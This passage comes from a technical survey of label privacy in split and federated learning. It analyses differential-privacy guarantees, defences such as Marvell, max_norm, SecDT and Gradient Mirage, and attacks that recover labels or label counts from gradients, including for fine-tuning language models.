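$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 0.731 at an epsilon of 1. Here AUC means the chance that the attack's score for Ana in a run with a positive label is higher than her score in a separate run with a negative one.

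An AUC above 0.731 does not necessarily mean that the guarantee failed. Yang and colleagues pooled the scores of many users to calculate the AUC, and those users differ in their features as well as their labels. If a score also reflects the features, the pooled AUC can exceed 0.731 without revealing anything more about any one user's label. The model itself had an AUC of 0.734 on new users, whose labels it had never seen. This fits the theorem by Wu and colleagues, in which label DP limits how much an attack can improve on the best guess from the features, not the attack's total success.

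However, features are unlikely to explain this attack's results. GradPerturb places the message on the line through g₀ and g₁, at a position given by ỹ. The attack therefore guesses "positive" exactly when ỹ is above 0.5, and ỹ depends only on the true label and the noise. If the AUC is computed from these binary guesses, it should equal e^ε/(1 + e^ε) for flipped labels and 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) for Laplace noise. Ten of the twelve results for this attack match the formulas to within 0.003. On Criteo with flipped labels at an epsilon of 1, for example, the reported and predicted AUCs are both 0.731.

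Both exceptions are from Avazu. They are the 0.779 and the 0.962 for Laplace noise at an epsilon of 10, where the formula gives 0.997. Features could affect the ranking if the attack ranked users by how much closer the message is to one gradient than to the other, because the distance between g₀ and g₁ varies from user to user. With flipped labels, though, this would not raise the AUC. If clickers tend to have a larger distance, they rank higher among users whose noisy label is positive and lower among users whose noisy label is negative, and the two effects cancel exactly.

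A mistake in the two runs or in the reported numbers seems more likely. If the Avazu run left 77.9% of labels unchanged, its true epsilon was 1.26. That would be an error in the experiment, and the proof for GradPerturb would still hold.

### When the labels are the text

Companies now also use split learning to fine-tune large language models that they can't run on their own computers. In this setting, the company owns all the data, and the possible attacker is the cloud server that does most of the computing.

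*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes two ways of dividing the model between a company and a server. In a two-part split, the company keeps the first few layers and sends the server both activations and labels, so the server doesn't need to infer the labels. In a three-part split, the company keeps the first and last layers. The server runs the middle layers and returns the result, and the company calculates the loss and sends back a gradient. The labels stay with the company, but this split requires twice as much communication.

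A language model's labels are the next tokens, so they are the input text shifted by one place. An attacker who recovers the labels has the text, so the gradient that the company sends to the server is as sensitive as the documents.

The attacker also starts with more knowledge than the advertising platform did. Fine-tuning usually begins from a public model and changes its weights only a little, so the server can use the public model's last layers as a stand-in for the company's. The survey describes an attack called BiSR that does this. BiSR also reconstructs a first version of the text from the activations and uses it to guide the search for tokens whose gradient matches the real one.

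Yang and colleagues' guarantee does not apply in this setting. It assumes the features are public, but in a language model each label is also part of the input for the next position. Changing one token therefore also changes the activations, and GradPerturb adds no noise to them. Yang and colleagues mention adding noise to the activations as a simple way to protect features, and leave better methods as an open problem.

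Even protecting the labels alone is difficult because there are so many possible tokens. Yang and colleagues' version of label flipping for k classes keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the company needs an epsilon of about 10.8 per token to keep half of the true labels. The guarantee is also much weaker for a whole document than for one token. If neighbouring datasets differ in an entire message of 200 tokens, an epsilon of 1 per token becomes 200.

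### Decoy rows that gave themselves away

*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines a system with three-part splitting in which the overlooked message was the gradient. A trusted computer held the text and the loss, and an untrusted cloud computer trained a replacement for the middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each transmission contained 80 rows of activations, 32 real and 48 decoys. The trusted computer clipped the activations, added Gaussian noise, and rotated and shuffled them. The system had passed its original privacy check, which covered only these activations.

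The trusted computer sent gradients to the cloud without clipping them or adding noise. The loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the cloud could separate the decoy rows from the real ones by looking for zeros. This worked on all 4,096 transmissions in each of nine runs. The result is not a failure of an epsilon guarantee, because none covered these gradients.

The attack was 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common token, which is right 5% to 6% of the time. It did not recover readable text. A control with shuffled labels showed no meaningful improvement. Once the attacker knew which rows were real, nearly all of the gain came from the activations in most runs where Politis and Pappas compared the two sources.

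They then tested a version in which the cloud replaced fewer layers, so that the model stayed accurate enough to use. In all six runs with an unprotected gradient, across two datasets, the system passed the check on the activations but failed when the check also covered the gradient. After they clipped each row of the gradient to a length of 0.01 and added Gaussian noise with a noise multiplier of 0.35, every attack they tried did no better than guessing. This protection raised the model's loss on held-out text by only about 0.01.

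The test for decoys after this repair was weak because it searched for exact zeros, and the noise makes every row nonzero. An attacker could rank the rows by length instead. If clipping shortened every real gradient, and each row had 64 coordinates as in the main system, a real row would still be longer than a decoy about 68% of the time. Politis and Pappas warn that the repaired system may not be safe, because they did not measure several kinds of attack, including those that combine observations from many training steps.

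## Defences that hide labels without an epsilon

Guaranteeing an epsilon for the whole transcript reduces accuracy, so researchers have looked for ways to protect labels in split learning that lose less accuracy. These defences aim to make known attacks fail for most users. Some add noise that depends on the label, while others change the labels, the gradients or how the model is divided. They can greatly reduce what a particular attack recovers, but they don't limit what a different attacker could learn about a user's label.

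### Why a company might treat the classes differently

Attacks on the returned gradients exploit differences between the gradient distributions of the two classes, such as a different average or spread for buyers. Adding different noise to each class can make the distributions overlap with much less total noise than adding the same noise to both.

Suppose both classes have the same average gradient, but in each of 1,600 coordinates, buyers' gradients have a standard deviation of 2 and other users' gradients have a standard deviation of 1. Buyers' gradients have a length of about 80 and the others about 40, so length reveals the label almost perfectly. If the company adds noise with a variance of 3 per coordinate to the non-buyers' gradients only, both classes have a variance of 4 and look the same. If it instead added noise of equal variance to everyone's gradients, the leak AUC would still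 be about 0.76 at a noise variance of 82 per coordinate.

However, an attacker who could calculate Ana's gradient for each label could infer her label just by checking whether the message contained any noise.

### How Marvell chooses its noise

Li and colleagues developed this idea into a defence called Marvell. They wanted the noise that minimises the leak AUC of the best possible attack on a single gradient. Because that is hard to calculate, Marvell minimises a quantity that bounds it. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of noisy gradients for the positive and negative classes, and let

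$$J=\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P₁‖P₀) is the average log-ratio of an output's probabilities under P₁ and P₀, for outputs drawn from P₁. If the two distributions are identical, J is zero. For any J below 4, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\text{leak AUC}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{\sqrt J}{2}-\frac J8 .$$

A J of 1 limits an attack's area under the curve (AUC) to 0.875, and a J of 0.1 limits it to 0.65. An attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most √J/2, and the limit is the largest AUC possible under that constraint. The limit is fairly loose. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, J is 1, but the best attack has an AUC of only 0.76.

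Unlimited noise would reduce J to zero and ruin the model, so Marvell also limits the total variance of the noise. If a share π of the users are positive, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the noise for the two classes, the limit is

$$\pi\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)\;\le\; s\,\lVert\Delta g\rVert^2 ,$$

where Δg is the difference between the average positive and negative gradients and s is an adjustable setting. To solve the problem, Li and colleagues assume that the gradients in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The best noise for class c then has the form

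$$\Sigma_c=a_c\,\frac{\Delta g\,\Delta g^{\top}}{\lVert\Delta g\rVert^2}+b_c I .$$

The first term adds noise along the line between the class averages, and the second adds noise equally in all directions. Only the class with the smaller natural spread gets the second term, which widens its spread to match the other class's. The company uses the labels in each batch to estimate the averages and spreads, then searches numerically for the remaining values.

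### Marvell's results and its weak points

On the ISIC skin images, unprotected gradients had a leak AUC close to 1 throughout training. With s = 4, Marvell reduced this to about 0.5 for both the norm attack and the direction attack. Li and colleagues also trained models on Criteo's advertising data, and ran each adjustable defence more than 20 times on each dataset. Marvell almost always gave a better trade-off between leakage and model quality than isotropic noise. Against the direction attack on ISIC, Marvell lowered the leak AUC to about 0.6, whereas even heavy isotropic noise left it above 0.9.

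These figures are for single messages, and Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use earlier gradients from the same person. A simple case suggests that this would work. Suppose the gradients within each class are identical and all the noise lies along the line between the classes. With s = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of twice the distance between the classes, and the best attack on one message has a leak AUC of 0.64. Marvell draws fresh noise each time, so an attacker who combined the messages from 16 passes would reach 0.92, and 16 is far fewer than the 1,000 passes used to train on ISIC.

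J is also an average, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every output. Li and colleagues call their limit on J "epsilon", but it is not the epsilon of differential privacy. Suppose a defence produces a particular output for one positive user in a thousand, and this output is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely for a negative user. If nothing else differs between the classes, J is about 0.01 and the leak AUC is at most 0.55. Yet an attacker who sees that output can raise their estimate of the probability that the user is positive from 3% to more than 99.8%.

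The noise formula also rules out a useful differential privacy guarantee. When one class gets noise only along Δg, its message always lies on a line that a well-informed attacker can calculate. If the other class gets noise in all directions, its message has zero probability of landing on that line, so the attacker can tell the two labels apart with certainty.

Even the platform could sometimes find the labels. If the company's part of the model is a single linear layer, as in the earlier exchange about Ana, every true gradient is a multiple of the layer's weights w, and so is Δg. After Marvell adds its noise, one class's messages still lie on a single line through zero, while the isotropic noise moves the other class's messages off it. The platform could therefore separate the classes by looking for messages that are exact multiples of each other, without knowing w. The company's part was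 more complicated in Li and colleagues' models, so this attack would not apply directly to their results.

### When the spread of the noise depends on the label

The usual proof for Gaussian noise assumes that changing a label moves the centre of the noise but leaves its spread unchanged. If the spread changes too, the proof no longer applies. Suppose that the company sends a number drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for a negative label and 2 for a positive one. The ratio of the two densities at x is

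$$\frac{p_{\text{positive}}(x)}{p_{\text{negative}}(x)}=\tfrac12\,e^{3x^2/8}.$$

The ratio is 2.2 at x = 2, about 200 at x = 4, and about 365,000 at x = 6. It grows without limit, so no finite epsilon holds when delta is zero. Allowing a delta of 10⁻⁵ excludes the most extreme outputs and gives a finite but large epsilon of about 28. With 1,600 independent coordinates instead of one, a typical positive message is about e¹²⁹⁰ times more likely under its true label than under the negative one.

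A defence can use the label to generate noise, as long as the resulting messages have similar distributions for both labels. GradPerturb meets this condition because its noisy label has the same spread in both cases.

### The longest gradient gets no noise

Li and colleagues also proposed a simpler defence, max_norm, which gives every gradient in a batch the same expected squared length. For user j, the company sends

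$$\tilde g_j=(1+\sigma_j z)\,g_j,\qquad \sigma_j=\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_{\max}\rVert^2}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}-1},$$

where z is a standard normal random number and g_max is the longest gradient in the batch. The noise lies along the user's own gradient, so it can lengthen, shorten or reverse it. Short gradients get more noise than long ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, max_norm matched Marvell and sometimes leaked less at the same model quality.

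The formula gives σ_j = 0 for the longest gradient, so the company sends it without noise. Suppose this is Ana's gradient. As in an earlier example, it is −0.7v, with a length of 7, for her true, positive label, and would be 0.3v, with a length of 3, for a negative one. The next longest gradient in the batch has a length of 5, so with a negative label, Ana's σ_j would be 4/3, and the company would send 0.3v times a continuous random number.

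Now let S contain only the output −0.7v. That output has probability 1 if Ana's label is positive and 0 if it is negative. The definition of differential privacy therefore requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which no delta below 1 satisfies, however large epsilon is. Ana's gradient would also reveal her label if it were the longest under both labels, because the company would then send a different exact value for each label. This follows from the published formula.

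Other long gradients are also poorly protected. The table gives the probability, Φ(1/σ_j), that a noisy gradient still points in its original direction.

| Length compared with the longest gradient | Probability of keeping its direction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 54% |

Users whose labels the model predicts worst, often the rare positives, are the least protected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that max_norm lacks a strong theoretical basis and that future attacks might break it.

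### Sampling, weights and clipping that depend on the label

Developers often treat classes differently to improve accuracy rather than privacy, especially when one class is rare. Doing so can also invalidate an epsilon calculated for ordinary DP-SGD, although careful accounting can give a valid epsilon in most cases.

One such step is class-balanced sampling, which fills half of each batch with positives. In the earlier run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and an average sampling rate of 1%, if 3% of the records are positive, balancing raises their sampling rate to 16.7% and lowers the rate for negatives to about 0.5%. If we extend Cherubin and colleagues' approximation to unequal rates, the limit on an attacker's accuracy rises from about 60% to 98%. A privacy accountant can handle this if the rates are fixed in advance and it uses them correctly. If the rates come from the private label counts,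 changing Ana's label also changes how often other records are sampled. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Mark Bun and others that data-dependent sampling can weaken a privacy guarantee.

Oversampling copies the records of the rare class. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that if each positive record appears m times in total, epsilon grows by a factor of m. To balance the classes, m has to be 9 if 10% of records are positive and up to 33 if 3% are, so an epsilon of 1 becomes 9 or 33. They also multiply delta by m, which is too small a factor. Applying the guarantee once per copy, as in the earlier two-step argument, multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε). With m = 9 and an epsilon of 1, a delta of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.047.

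SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying, creates new positive records by blending a real one with one of its nearest neighbours. Each real record can influence many artificial ones, so the privacy loss is greater. In an example by Rosenblatt and colleagues with 25 features, five neighbours and one new record for each real positive, an epsilon of 1 becomes 213. That figure is an upper bound, but *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) presents attacks that expose the real records behind SMOTE's output. A safer method is to train a generator of artificial records with differential privacy and then draw as many positives as needed. Drawing them uses no additional epsilon because it is post-processing. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on such records performed best on average.

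Developers can also give errors on positive records more weight in the loss. Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that this leaves the epsilon of DP-SGD unchanged if clipping comes after the weighting, because each gradient still has a length of at most C. Their proof works for fixed weights. If the weights depend on the label counts, changing Ana's label slightly changes everyone's weight. With 300 positives among 10,000 records, this could move the gradient sum for a typical batch of 600 by 0.12C, on top of the 2C from Ana's own gradient. Basing the weights on publicly known class shares, or on shares estimated with differential privacy, would avoid the problem.

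Similar reasoning applies to using a separate clipping length for each class. If the lengths C₁ and C₀ are fixed in advance and the sum gets the same noise regardless of the labels, changing a label moves the sum by at most C₁ + C₀, and a privacy accountant can use that bound. If a company instead sends separate gradients and scales each one's noise to its class's clipping length, the spread of the noise reveals the label.

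Privacy accounting can't fix a defence that adds noise only to the nonzero rows of a gradient. If a model stores one row of parameters for each label and updates only the row for the true label, the other rows of the gradient stay at exactly zero. Those zeros reveal Ana's label, just as they revealed the decoys in Politis and Pappas's system. The developer has to add noise to every row or select the rows with a differentially private method.

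### Giving the platform fewer layers

Other defences change what the platform holds or receives, rather than the noise. Liu and colleagues moved the cut between the two parts of the network so that the company ran more of the layers. Lower layers carry less information about the labels, so the platform's activations should reveal less.

They reused the two attacks from their experiment with regrouped labels. One clusters the activations, and the other, model completion, fine-tunes the platform's layers on a few labelled examples. The table shows the attacks' accuracy with the cut at the second-to-last layer and with the cut three layers earlier.

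| Data | Random guessing | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Completion, late cut | Completion, early cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10% | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| Small photographs (CINIC-10) | 10% | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10% | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
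| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2.3% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The full model's accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that moving the cut by three layers reduces the attacks to random guessing, but only clustering on CINIC-10 came close to that. Model completion still identified almost two thirds of the house numbers and traffic signs. An attacker could probably do better by adding new layers to replace the ones that moved, because the platform still has all its features. Moving the cut can't protect a label that can be predicted from the features and a few examples.

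It also does not protect the returned gradients. Liu and colleagues report that the different roles of the two parts had virtually no effect on an attack that uses the signs of gradients for the model's outputs. An attack that clusters gradients did poorly in their tests, even on handwritten digits, although Liu and Lyu had recovered every training label with such an attack. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to assume that clustering fails in general.

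Moving the cut also means that the company has to do more of the computing and that the activations it receives reveal more about the platform's features. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against moving the cut too far and recommend combining this defence with others. *VMask* (2025) proposes masking layers instead. It also describes cryptographic methods that keep model parameters secret. These methods can stop inference attacks, but they may require too much computing and communication to be practical.

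### Sending a substitute gradient

*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the gradient and the label. To make a substitute gradient, the company draws random numbers from a normal distribution fitted to past gradients, and redraws them until they pass a test that compares them with the true gradient. It then rearranges them so that the largest number goes where the true gradient had its largest entry, and so on down to the smallest.

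The company also replaces each label with the prediction of a second model, the teacher. It keeps the teacher's top k classes, gives most of the weight to the top one and splits the rest equally among the others. This step adds no random noise. A third component discards unusually large gradients to stop attackers who manipulate their own training.

Yan and colleagues tested LADSG on six datasets of images, text, loans and breast tissue. They used a passive attack that fine-tunes the platform's layers, an active one that also manipulates training, and a direct one that reads the signs of gradients. Without protection, the attacks succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. LADSG reduced their success rates by 30% to 60%, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time, the attack success rate was 27.0% with the full system, 29.0% with substitute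 gradients alone and 32.5% with replaced labels alone.

The rearranging is the weak point because it preserves the order of the true gradient's entries. In the earlier three-class example, Ana's gradient for the model's outputs was (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), with the smallest entry in the position of her true label. A substitute might be (0.4, −0.1, −0.6). An attacker can no longer look for the only negative entry, but the smallest entry is still in the same position. If the company sends gradients for the outputs directly, an attacker can therefore defeat the substitution completely by looking for the smallest entry. Replacing the labels as well would hide the true label only where the teacher's top prediction was wrong. When the company has more layers, the order reveals the label less directly but still preserves much of the pattern that clustering attacks use.

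### Training on fake classes

*Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SecDT, a defence in which the company divides each true class into several fake ones. With two true classes and eight fake ones, for example, it randomly assigns each buyer to one of four fake classes and each non-buyer to one of the other four. It then trains the model to predict the fake class. To predict the true class, it adds up the probabilities of the four fake classes in each group.

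The company also scales every gradient in a batch to the same length, which removes the signal the norm attack uses. Finally, it adds random numbers to the fake labels to hide how many fake classes there are.

The table gives results for the two advertising datasets. Each cell contains the attack's AUC followed by the model's own AUC in that experiment.

| Data | Norm attack | Direction attack | Spectral attack | Model completion |
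|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
| Avazu | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.75 |

Eight fake classes were enough to bring the first three attacks close to their lowest AUC. Model completion became less effective only once the company used 20. On three image datasets with ten classes each, model completion was correct 13% to 17% of the time.

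Jiang, Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to find the number of fake classes. The attacker groups the gradients into different numbers of clusters and chooses the number that fits best. This usually worked without noise, but rarely with it.

An attacker may not need the exact number. If 3% of users are buyers and there are eight fake classes, each fake class of buyers contains 0.75% of users and each of the others contains 24.25%. An attacker who can find even some of the clusters can tell from their sizes which ones contain buyers. On balanced data, a few labelled examples from each cluster would reveal its true class.

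The added noise doesn't provide differential privacy either. The company starts with a label that has a 1 for the chosen fake class and 0 for the rest, then adds to each entry a random number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a noise level μ. The chosen entry is always at least 1 and the others are at most μ, so the largest entry identifies the fake class whenever μ is below 1. The model's accuracy fell markedly once μ exceeded 0.5. Someone who knew the other users' labels could work out which fake classes contain buyers and then read Ana's label from her fake one.

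### Hiding part of a text's gradient

For language models, *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes the returned gradient inconsistent with the text. The company trains its own layers on every token, but calculates the gradient it returns to the server from a subset that changes at each step. It multiplies each selected token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000, then randomly changes the gradient's direction. An attacker who searches for text that would produce the observed gradient is therefore misdirected, because the real text would not produce it.

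Miao and colleagues tested this on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and report that it protects much better than existing defences at a similar model quality. Two of those defences were weak, which supports the researchers' approach. In one set of results, when the company deleted part of each gradient or randomly replaced some entries with noise, the attack's reconstructions still scored between 0.94 and 1.00 for overlap with the true text, where 1 is a perfect match.

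Gradient Mirage has an epsilon, but it covers only the gradient's direction. Its guarantee, a form of metric differential privacy, weakens as the angle between two possible directions grows. For directions at right angles, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of up to e^(1.57ε). For opposite directions, the limit is e^(3.14ε).

The guarantee covers the gradient's direction but not its length. Suppose the company selects a single token, and one candidate for it would produce a gradient twice as long as another. After the random scaling, the length is between 1,500 and 2,000 times the shorter gradient if the candidate with the shorter gradient is correct, and between 3,000 and 4,000 times if the other is. These ranges do not overlap, so the length alone reveals the correct candidate. With many tokens the scaling hides more, but the guarantee for the direction does not quantify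 how much.

### What average-case protection is good for

These defences are most useful when the harm depends on how many labels an attacker recovers. For example, an advertiser may mainly want to stop a platform from compiling a list of its customers. If the list is little better than a random selection, a few exposed purchases may not matter much. The platform in split learning also knows less than the attacker that differential privacy assumes.

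Each patient needs individual protection, which a low leak AUC does not guarantee. If a defence exposes 1% of positive patients completely and hides everyone else perfectly, its leak AUC is only 0.505, so a hospital that looked at this number alone would miss the exposed patients. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever somebody published a new attack, and to test attacks that combine messages from throughout training.

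A company can combine the two kinds of protection by randomising each label once, with a known epsilon, and then applying Marvell, max_norm or fake classes to the randomised labels. If it never uses the true labels again, the epsilon still holds for Ana's label even if an attacker completely breaks the second defence.

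## Many records that share a label

An epsilon for single records limits what an attacker can learn from any one record, but some secrets appear in many records. Suppose Ana's phone takes part in federated learning with 100 daily readings from a health app, and every reading is labeled with the same diagnosis. Hiding any one label does little for Ana, because the other 99 still reveal the diagnosis.

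### What a group of records costs

The two-step argument for a changed label extends to any number of changes. If a guarantee of (ε, δ) holds for a change of one label, then for datasets D and D′ that differ in k labels,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

Researchers call this weaker guarantee group privacy. With an epsilon of 0.5 for each of Ana's 100 readings, the epsilon for the diagnosis is up to 50. If delta is zero and the attacker starts at even odds, one reading can raise their belief in the diagnosis to at most 62%, ten readings to 99.3%, and all 100 to practical certainty. With a delta of 10⁻⁵ for each label, the group's delta passes 1 at the 23rd label, and the formula no longer gives any guarantee.

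A simple attack demonstrates the loss. Suppose the phone flips each label with 38% probability, which is randomised response at an epsilon of 0.5. If all 100 true labels are positive, about 62 of the noisy labels will be positive, and if all are negative, about 38 will be. An attacker who guesses the majority label is right 99.4% of the time. The guarantee for single labels still holds, because if one reading's label differed from the rest, the attacker could hardly tell which reading it was.

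The noise in DP-SGD has the same limitation. Flipping k labels can move the sum of clipped gradients by 2kC instead of 2C, while the noise stays the same. For a single step and even odds, the earlier limit of Φ(1/σ) therefore becomes

$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 5, the limit is 58% for one label and 98% for ten labels flipped together. The 98% limit requires all ten gradient changes to point in the same direction, and it would fall to 74% if they were at right angles to one another. Records with the same label and similar features have similar gradients, so the true figure for Ana's readings is probably close to the worst case.

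Calculating a group's epsilon from the noise is better than deriving it from the epsilon for one record. In this step, the epsilon for one label is about 1.6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. For ten labels, the group formula gives an epsilon of 16, but its delta is above 1, so the guarantee is worthless. The direct calculation gives an epsilon of about 24 at the original delta.

### Reading label counts from a summed gradient

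A client in federated learning usually sends the server an average over many examples, which can still reveal how many of them carry each label. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack, Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), that recovers these counts.

The attacker takes the gradient of the last layer's weights, which has one row per class, and adds up the entries in each row. Suppose that the batch contains B examples and that the activations entering the last layer add up to roughly the same total, A, for each of them. If λ_i examples have label i and the model gives that class an average probability of r̄_i, the row total is

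$$g_i\;\approx\;A\left(\bar r_i-\frac{\lambda_i}{B}\right)=m\,\lambda_i+s_i,\qquad m=-\frac{A}{B},\quad s_i=A\,\bar r_i .$$

As in the sign rule for a single example, a negative total proves that the label is present if activations are never negative. The total's magnitude shows how often the label occurs, because each occurrence lowers the total by the same amount, A/B. The offset s_i differs between classes and reflects how strongly the model already favours each one.

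Here is an invented batch of ten biopsies with A = 3, so each occurrence lowers the total by 0.3.

| Class | Average prediction | Row total | Offset | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Borderline | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Positive | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |

The total for "borderline" is above zero even though one patient has that label. "Negative" and "positive" have equal totals but different counts, so the attacker needs the offsets. LLG takes three steps:

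1. It adds every class with a negative total to its list of labels, and raises that class's total by 0.3 to remove the occurrence it has just counted. The list now holds "negative" and "positive".
2. It subtracts the offsets, which leaves totals of −1.5, −0.3 and −0.6.
3. It repeatedly picks the class with the lowest total, adds it to the list and raises its total by 0.3, until the list has ten entries. This adds five negatives, one borderline and two positives, which completes the correct counts.

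The attacker has to estimate m and the offsets. With only the gradient, they estimate m from the negative totals and set the offsets to zero. If they also have the model, they can feed it blank or random images with chosen labels and measure how the totals change. Real images of the same classes give the best estimates.

Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG on four image datasets, using untrained models and batches of up to 128 images. The attack recovered more than 98% of the labels when it had real images for calibration, and between about 75% and 100% without them. When clients trained on ten batches before sending an update, the range was 55% to 90%. The attack also weakened as the model learned. Against a model that classified handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy, it still recovered over 60% of the labels, compared with about 32% for guessing.

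They also tried clipping each client's gradient and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a clipping length of 1, the attack did no better than guessing on larger batches, but the model's accuracy fell from over 93% to about 52%. Clipping lengths of 5 and 10 kept accuracy between 86% and 91% but did not stop the attack.

Wainakh and colleagues report an epsilon of about 11.5 over 100 rounds, which cannot be right for the message they attacked. With a clipping length of 1, so little noise gives a single message an epsilon of about 92, even if the only secret is whether the client took part. An epsilon of 11.5 is plausible for the sum of the 100 clients' messages in a round, because the sum contains the noise of all 100. The attack's failure therefore doesn't show that an epsilon of 11.5 is safe for one client's message.

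Later attacks relax some of LLG's requirements. For cases where the client encrypts part of the gradient, *GDBR* (2024) recovers labels from the gradients of earlier layers, and it works best on layers close to the output. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) show that a malicious server can send each client a differently altered model and then work out every client's label counts from the sum of their updates alone, with 100% accuracy when there is no noise.

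A server that follows the protocol may learn much less from a sum of clients' updates than from a single update. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) fine-tuned the last layer of a sketch classifier without differential privacy. Their attack counted seven of eight labels correctly from one client's update. It counted about 75% correctly from the sum of five or ten clients' updates, while a guess of equal counts would have scored 80%. They deliberately chose sketches that were hard for the model to classify, which made the gradients unusual, so ordinary sketches might leak more.

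### Label-distribution attacks under noise

Several recent attacks try to recover the share of each label in a client's data despite differential privacy noise. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this by simulating the client. *EC-LDA* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) attack graph learning, where each record is a node, such as a person in a social network, and the model also uses the node's neighbours. A related study, *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026), infers which broad group a client's data belongs to when clients choose different epsilons.

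In the table, "misplaced" means the share of the client's records that the inferred distribution puts in the wrong class.

| Attack | Data | Attacker | What epsilon covers | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Images, news articles | Passive server with its own labelled data | Not stated | 3% to 5% misplaced | 13% misplaced at an epsilon of 1, 7% at 5, 6% at 40 |
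| Cheng and colleagues | Citation and social networks | Malicious server without real data | One node, or one label | Cosine similarity to the true shares of at least 0.999 | Almost unchanged with node-level noise, worse with noisy labels |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | Citation and shopping networks | Passive server with a fifth of the original data | Not stated | 5% to 11% misplaced when classes are split at random | Generally worse at smaller epsilons |
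| Riya and colleagues | Household electricity use, images | Passive server with historical data and each client's epsilon | One client's update in one round | Nearly all updates traced to their client | Correct group in 41% of cases at epsilons up to 1, 63% up to 4, 81% above 4 |

Ma and colleagues' server creates hundreds of virtual clients with known label shares. After every round, it records the accuracy of each one's model on each class, and it trains a neural network to infer the shares from that history. It can add matching noise to the virtual clients so that the network learns to allow for it. For comparison, if the shares of ten classes are uniformly random, guessing equal shares misplaces about 35% of records on average.

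They describe the noise as local differential privacy, which normally covers everything a client sends, but the epsilon more likely applies to single records or single rounds. If an epsilon of 1 covered the client's whole contribution, an attacker could tell two equally likely label distributions apart at most 73% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the attack misplacing only 13% of the records, unless the distributions varied very little. At an epsilon of 1, the model's accuracy was only 50%, compared with 89% at an epsilon of 40.

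LLG's main source of error is its assumption that every example has the same total activation. Cheng and colleagues remove this source of error by having the server shrink all the parameters before sending out the model, which makes the activations nearly equal. The server then discards that round's training. On the same graphs, a version of LLG that uses the model but no real data had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to 0.59.

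Reducing the node-level epsilon hardly affected their attack. They explain that the noise cancels when the attacker adds up a row of the gradient. More precisely, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the signal can grow in proportion to that number. This result is consistent with the guarantee, which hides one node among the hundreds or thousands that a client holds, since changing one node barely changes the label shares.

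Noisy labels appeared to work better, because the attack recovered the shares of the noisy labels instead of the true shares. But an attacker who knows how the client randomised the labels can correct for the noise. Suppose 10% of a client's 2,000 labels are positive and the client uses randomised response at an epsilon of 1. About 31.5% of the noisy labels will be positive. The attacker knows that each label had a 26.9% chance of being flipped, and can work back to 10% with a typical error of about 2 percentage points.

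Nakarmi and colleagues train their attack on simulated federated runs, using only the last-layer updates. When classes were split at random, the attack misplaced far fewer records than random guessing, which misplaced 17% to 53%. They also claim good results for clients dominated by one class, but their table shows that on Cora, a citation network, the attack misplaced 55% of such a client's records and random guessing 48%. They also tested differential privacy on Cora, where the attack improved as epsilon rose, except at epsilons of 2 and 3.

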